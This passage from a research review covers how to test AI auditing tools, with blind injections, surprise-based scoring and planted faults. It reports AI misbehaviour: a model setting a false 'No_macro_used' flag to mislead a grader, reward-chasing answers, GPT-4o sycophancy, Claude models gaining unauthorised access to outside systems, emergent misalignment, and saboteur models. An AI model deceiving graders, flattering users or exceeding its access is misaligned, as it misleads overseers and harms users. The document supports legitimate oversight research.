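Another finding from the tool has weaker support. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and meant the variable to mislead the grader, although the model didn't mention this reasoning in its written output. Anyone can check that the variable's value was incorrect, but the evidence for the motive comes from the tool.

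The researchers examined similar behaviour in Opus 4.6. They asked it for an odd number while its instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then repeated the intervention from the couplet experiment, but changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description. This produced more odd answers than a random change to the model's activity. The experiment supports the claim that the tool can detect beliefs about rewards, but it used a different model. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

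### Goblins and version comparisons

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that no evaluation was designed to detect. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

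The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one. OpenAI then found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions of goblins also increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, which suggests the habit spread beyond the personality. Some outputs that contained the words had gone back into the training data and probably reinforced the habit.

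Several kinds of evidence therefore point to the same cause, and mentions of goblins became less common after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. They increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality but began training before OpenAI identified the problem. Training two versions that differed only in the Nerdy reward would separate its effect from those of other changes. OpenAI also checked mentions of other animals for false alarms and found that raccoons and pigeons were part of the habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

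Kempf and colleagues note that standard evaluations test only what their designers had in mind, and few designers would think to test how often a model mentions goblins. Comparing versions avoids part of this problem because the older model provides a baseline. A 175% increase in goblin mentions is noticeable even if nobody knows what the correct number is. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* found that agents comparing two models did better than agents examining one when the change was subtle. On a model trained to have a secret behaviour, however, the comparison agents found real differences but missed the secret behaviour. The post attributes this to the model rather than the agents.

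### Testers who thought the model felt off

In the GPT-4o case, some expert testers sensed a problem that the formal tests missed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

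OpenAI launched the update because of positive results from users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By the Sunday after the launch, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April. The company later said that launching it was "the wrong call" and concluded that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measures.

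The A/B test resembled an agreement score because it measured how much people liked the answers, and this kind of test can reward sycophancy. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this contributed to the problem. The A/B test used the same kind of rating, so relying on these ratings may have both increased the sycophancy and made it harder to detect.

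The testers' reports were hard to act on because they were vague. Sycophancy wasn't explicitly part of the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The newsletter Interconnects adds that models often feel odd during development. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has only a 12% chance of having a serious fault.

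At those odds, the testers' unease was a clearer reason to investigate than to cancel the launch, though OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. The goblin investigation also began with a hunch, but the researcher named words that colleagues could count. If OpenAI had turned the testers' unease into a specific claim, such as that the new version praised bad ideas more often than the old one, it might have been able to test that claim before launch.

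OpenAI has since used language models to search for problems in user conversations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had the models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight messages in a row with the same kind of offer, and the repetition annoyed the user even though no single message was a problem.

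Sheahan partly validated this method by showing that the judges reproduced well-known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which Sheahan calls a strong sanity check. This shows that the judges can detect real differences, but a method that found only what users had already posted online would also pass. Sheahan also compared the judges with human experts on conversations that contained both harmless and problematic behaviour. Better models found more of the real problems without raising too many false alarms. The method may still be poorly suited to detecting faults like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which can improve a user's mood.

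### Surprises that never reach publication

These cases can't provide a detection rate. Each finding became public only because somebody noticed it, believed it enough to investigate, and published the result. Six such successes could come from seven real surprises or from 600. Success rates like those from auditing games aren't available for real systems.

The published record also omits most false alarms, because researchers have little reason to write about an odd result that turned out to be noise. The published cases therefore don't show how often the same tools mislead people. They may also overrepresent surprises with a clear cause and an easy remedy, like the goblin story, because companies are more comfortable publishing those than faults they can't explain or fix.

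Even a published explanation may be wrong. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. It had seen no warning of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. In its first report, Anthropic largely accepted the models' written reasoning, which described the systems as simulated. Researchers later re-ran one model from points in the original record with clearer signs that the systems were real, and its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that it should have relied less on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

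The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed an incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four known cases is some evidence that the wider search works. But a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and any unknown incidents may be harder to recognise.

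## Test designs that reward unexpected findings

In most of the real cases, nobody had written down what they expected the model to do, so it is hard to judge how surprising the findings were. People who already know a result often think they could have predicted it. Testers can avoid this problem by recording auditors' expectations before anyone uses the tool, then rewarding the tool for findings that correct those expectations.

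### A score for correcting expectations

Suppose auditors estimate the probability that a model has a certain behaviour, use a tool, and then estimate it again. Once somebody has established whether the behaviour is present, testers can look up the probability that the auditors gave to the true answer before they used the tool (p) and afterwards (q). The tool's score is

log₂(q / p).

A tool scores +1 bit if it doubles the probability of the true answer and −1 bit if it halves that probability. A tool that only repeats expectations leaves q equal to p and scores 0, no matter how often the auditors are right.

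| Belief that the behaviour is present | Score if present | Score if absent | The change pays if it is in the right direction more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 0 | 0 | |
| Rises from 2% to 60% | +4.9 | −1.3 | 21% of the time |
| Rises from 90% to 95% | +0.1 | −1.0 | 93% of the time |
| Falls from 90% to 30% | −1.6 | +2.8 | 36% of the time |

In the second row, a tool's gains and losses balance when it is right a fraction r of the time, where 4.9r = 1.3(1 − r), so r ≈ 0.21. Such reports can therefore be wrong more often than right and still raise the tool's score on average. A tool gains almost nothing by confirming what the auditors already believed. As the last row shows, it can also gain points by showing that a behaviour everyone expected is absent.

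On the 100 questions in the earlier example, tool A would score 0 bits and tool B about 18 bits if the auditors began 90% sure of each answer and updated correctly.

The rule comes from prediction markets, which pay people for accurate forecasts. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a rule that lets anyone change the current forecast. They receive the score of their new forecast and pay the score of the one they replaced. A person who changes nothing gains nothing, and people maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe. For example, if reports like the one in the second row are right only 30% of the time, auditors who move the forecast to 60% will earn 0.57 bits on average, while those who move it to 30% will earn 0.83.

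The scores also add up when auditors use several tools in turn. If one tool raises the probability of a true finding from 2% to 20% and another then raises it to 60%, they score 3.3 and 1.6 bits, for the same total of 4.9 bits as a single rise from 2% to 60%. But if both tools reveal the same evidence, the one the auditors use first gets all the credit, so testers should vary the order.

Logarithmic scoring rewards large corrections to small probabilities. Testers could use squared errors instead, but a move from 2% to 60% would then have to be right more than 31% of the time to raise an auditor's average score. However, under logarithmic scoring, an auditor who gives the truth a probability of zero loses infinitely many points. Testers can prevent this by limiting answers to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%.

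### Honest and competent forecasts

Auditors who want a tool to look good can understate what they expected. Suppose they privately think a behaviour has a 20% chance of being present but write down 2%. If the tool then raises their estimate to 60% and the behaviour is present, the tool scores 4.9 bits instead of 1.6.

Prediction markets have a similar problem. Ghoneim and Williamson warn in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) that participants may delay their reports or make false ones to earn more, and that the conditions that guarantee honesty are hard to meet in practice. According to *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020), forecasters will be truthful if each can report only once and believes the others are rational. This is a reason to have different people state p and q, and to pay those who state p for the accuracy of their own forecasts.

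Using two groups creates another difficulty, because the second group may be better at auditing. To reduce this risk, testers can assign people at random, give both groups the same amount of time with the model, and give only the second group the tool. The score then measures what the tool adds to an ordinary investigation.

The forecasters must also be reasonably good. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase a failure such as deception. When asked directly, leading language models gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't only 48–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more elaborate system reached 80% by combining a language model's ratings of the training data with how often each failure had occurred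 in other models and how prone the target model already was to it.

If testers took p from a weak forecaster, a tool could score well without examining the model. About 22% of the benchmark's test cases showed an increase. If the forecaster gave every case a probability of 5%, a tool that always answered 22% would earn an average of 0.25 bits per question. The starting forecast should therefore include whatever people can learn from base rates and training data.

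### Findings that nobody listed

Auditors can state p only for behaviours that somebody has named. The anomaly score for image classifiers avoided this by measuring how unusual a model's explanations were, but it couldn't identify what was wrong. Another solution is to wait until the tool has reported a behaviour, then ask someone who hasn't seen the evidence whether they would expect it.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) rewarded unexpected findings in a language model's search for patterns in 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. The system proposed a hypothesis and asked the model several times whether it was true. It then ran an experiment on the data, showed the model the result and asked again. The search favoured lines of enquiry in which the result had moved the model's average belief across 50%.

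People with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technical subjects also found about 67% of the resulting discoveries surprising. When the search favoured hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, the figure was only 11%. Measuring a change in belief therefore worked much better than asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising.

AutoDiscovery rewards a change in belief without independently checking that the new belief is true. This may be acceptable when the experiment is a simple calculation, and reviewers judged that 98% of a sample of its experiments were implemented correctly. But an oversight tool can produce convincing but false reports, so its score should also depend on a separate test of its claims.

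Human auditors can use the same approach. Testers could mix a tool's reports with invented ones, show the list to people who know the model but not the tool's output, and ask how likely each claim is. The invented claims stop people from assuming that everything on the list is true. But they have to be about as specific and strange as the tool's, or people will be able to tell them apart.

Expectations also have to change during an audit. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, noticed that AutoDiscovery compared every result with the model's initial expectations, so it rewarded findings that followed from earlier ones. When the model's expectations took related earlier findings into account, the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Experts agreed that earlier results were informative about 13 of 44 supposedly surprising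 findings in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

An audit could make the same mistake. Once the engineer knows that her classifier relies on the hospital's tag, a report that it also does so for left knees should score very low. Updating the score may not be enough to improve investigations. In the 2026 experiments, the search did not find more new surprises when only its reward changed. It improved by about 31% after the researchers also made it avoid hypotheses that earlier findings had made likely and favour ones unlike those it had tested.

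### Forecasts before results

Social scientists have begun to collect expectations routinely. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) notes that people often judge a new result by how surprising it is, but researchers have no systematic way to record what their colleagues believed beforehand. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt launched a platform where researchers can post a survey to collect forecasts about a planned study. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, the surveys take 5 to 15 minutes and most forecasts come from professors and graduate students, though some projects also ask policymakers or the public.

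Researchers can read the forecasts before they run a study and measure more carefully whatever people are unsure about. Auditors could likewise spend more of their limited time on those uncertain areas. Forecasts can also make a negative result more interesting, because finding no effect is informative if most experts predicted an effect.

AI researchers have already tried a version of this. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published experiments in which they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or praising Nazis. They called this emergent misalignment.

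Before announcing the outcome, the team asked other researchers to rate possible results of the experiments. Owain Evans, who worked on the experiments, told 80,000 Hours that the team didn't tell these researchers it already had a surprising result, and that they "did not expect the result". He also knew of no theory that had predicted it.

The survey is better evidence of surprise than the team's own memory, but the team already knew the answer when it ran the survey and may have unintentionally chosen alternatives that made the result look more surprising. Evans describes it as "a little survey", so it is also weak evidence about the field as a whole. The score requires probabilities, so ratings of how expected a result is can't replace p.

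A survey can show only that a finding is surprising, so the evidence that this one was true came from other experiments. When the researchers removed the security flaws from the training code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for insecure code, such as for a computer security class. These controls suggest that the misalignment came from training the model to write harmful code for an unsuspecting user, not from training on code in general.

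### A fake signal that could have been real

LIGO, a pair of American observatories, looks for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space-time. In 2010, nobody had detected one directly. LIGO and Virgo, its European partner, had agreed that a few members could secretly add fake signals to the data. According to LIGO, there could be "zero, one, or maybe more" fake signals, and a sealed envelope would contain the answer.

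On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared. The scientists knew it might be fake but treated it as real and alerted telescopes to search for an afterglow. They estimated that noise would produce such a signal only once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. When the envelope was opened in March 2011, in front of about 300 people, they learned that the signal was fake.

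This blind injection tested the whole process, including whether the instruments would show an extraordinary finding and whether the scientists would notice it, believe it and agree to publish it. According to LIGO's slides about the event (2017), it also helped that the scientists knew the signal might be an injection. Some hoped for a Nobel Prize and others assumed that the signal was fake, but this possibility gave everyone a reason to doubt their own view.

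The answer key contained mistakes. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged, while the envelope described a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours, the team discovered that the injection software had used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error. After they allowed for both faults, the analysis recovered the right values, so grading it against the original key would have marked correct work as wrong.

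One success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists six occasions for blind injections during the S6 observing run, some of which were only tests of the procedure. The search found one event above the noise.

The exercise also took months of work by hundreds of scientists. One of them recalls in Nautilus how the team "teetered between exhilaration and exhaustion" without knowing whether the effort was worthwhile. Secret tests can also make real discoveries harder to accept. After LIGO detected its first real signal in 2015, the physicist Matthew Evans (2015) presented evidence that it wasn't a normal injection and discussed "rogue injections" that somebody might have made without recording them.

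An AI company could occasionally slip a model with a planted fault into its ordinary pre-release audits, much as researchers added test mammograms to radiologists' normal work. This would measure how well auditors perform when they don't know they are being tested. The company would need reliable records so that nobody releases the test model or dismisses a real fault as a test.

### Choosing the planted behaviours

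If a tool's developers choose the planted behaviours, they will probably choose ones that the tool can find. An outside team reduces this bias but can still plant only behaviours it can imagine.

Audits of real models can be just as narrow. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated audit of four behaviours, including tampering with the model's own evaluation, in 16 scenarios. In the transcripts the developers reviewed, several comparison models scored 0 for trying to copy themselves elsewhere. The option never came up, because the models didn't detect that a shutdown would interrupt their work. A score of 0 is therefore weak evidence about what these models would do if they detected this.

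Testers could ask forecasters to rate how likely each behaviour on a long list is, and then plant some of the least expected ones. But very strange behaviours may be unlike real faults. Auditors who know testers do this will also start to expect strange behaviours, which reduces the reward for finding them.

Another option is to choose flawed training data and let the behaviour develop on its own. In the forecasting benchmark, researchers trained models on 32 datasets and measured which of 16 failures increased, so they had ground truth without designing every outcome. This requires a lot of training and measurement, and it misses failures outside the 16.

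The benchmark used multiple-choice questions, so its measurements may also be a poor guide to real behaviour. Removing suspicious examples from ordinary training data usually reduced misaligned answers to these questions but led to little improvement in simulated conversations.

### Clean models and the price of false alarms

Measuring false alarms often takes more clean models than people expect. If a tool wrongly accuses 5% of clean models, a test with ten clean models has a 60% chance of showing no false alarms (0.95¹⁰). To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, testers need to see no false alarms across 59 clean models. At the pace of the sabotage audit, where one person examined five models in two hours, this would take about 24 hours of human work. Automated auditors greatly reduce that work.

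Clean models should also resemble the faulty ones in every other respect. In the sabotage audit, the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the comparison difficult. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding all three saboteurs would have been trivial if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released ones. The audit might then have tested only whether auditors could recognise an unusually trained model. Auditors also shouldn't know how many models are clean. LIGO's "zero, one, or maybe more" is a good rule for this.

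AuditBench doesn't penalize wrong guesses, but the logarithmic score does. Under that score, an agent that raised its probability for each of ten claims from 2% to 60% would lose 6.7 bits if only one claim were true. If it had raised each probability to only 10%, it would gain 1.2 bits. Auditors can still submit tentative ideas, as long as they are honest about how uncertain they are.

A fixed penalty for false alarms is simpler but can discourage useful reports. If a correct report earns g points and a false alarm loses c points, reporting raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above c/(c + g). If g and c are equal, the threshold is 50%, so an auditor trying to maximize their score should withhold a finding they consider 45% likely, even if it would be serious and easy to check. If g is nine times c, the threshold falls to 10%. Testers should set these values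 based on the resources needed to check a report and the harm a missed fault could cause.

### Credit for findings outside the answer key

An auditor should get credit for finding a real fault that nobody planted, but only after a check that doesn't depend on the tool. The auditor first has to turn the finding into a specific prediction, a step that was missing when testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o. Someone who hasn't seen the original evidence can then test the prediction on new prompts, or change the supposed cause and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

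These checks take time and effort. If a habit appears in one reply out of 300, testers need about 900 new replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and more to show that it is more common than in another model. The final scores will also be delayed, and claims that nobody knows how to test will get no credit even if they are true.

The people or models that check a tool should be unlikely to share its mistakes. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) used separate copies of one language model to audit an analysis by the same kind of model. The copies caught errors, including a false claim that a control condition was clean. But the researchers worried that models from one family might overlook the same problems, so they had a different company's model reclassify 87 statements without seeing the earlier decisions. Agreement between different models does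 not prove that a classification is correct, but it is stronger evidence than agreement between copies.

Testers should also record how many unplanted claims each auditor submits. Otherwise, an auditor could submit hundreds of weak claims and get credit for the few that happen to be right. The logarithmic score discourages this if the auditor has to state a probability for each claim, although somebody still has to pay for the checks.

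### Tuning on the test

Developers need some examples with known answers to improve a tool, but if they use the final test for this, they will fit the tool to the faults in that test. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models that covered six of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. They judged the tools' output directly during development because running the full agent for every change would have taken too much computing power. At least two of the six behaviours also appear in the published results. Separate scores for the other eight would better show how the tools perform on unfamiliar faults.

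To test for surprises, developers need to hold back more than new copies of a familiar fault. The forecasting benchmark's final test used both models and datasets that were left out of the forecaster's training, and the five test models were the most capable of the 17. An auditing test could similarly keep whole types of behaviour, and whole methods of planting them, out of development. Developers would then have fewer examples to learn from, and tools would probably score lower.

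An outside organisation could keep the final test models secret and limit how often each developer can submit a tool. The limit matters because a developer who submits 50 versions and keeps the best will gradually fit the tool to the secret models, even if the developer sees only the scores. But strict secrecy makes it hard to learn why a tool failed. The organisation could publish each set of models after one round of testing and then replace it, but this requires a steady supply of new models, and a good model can take months to build.
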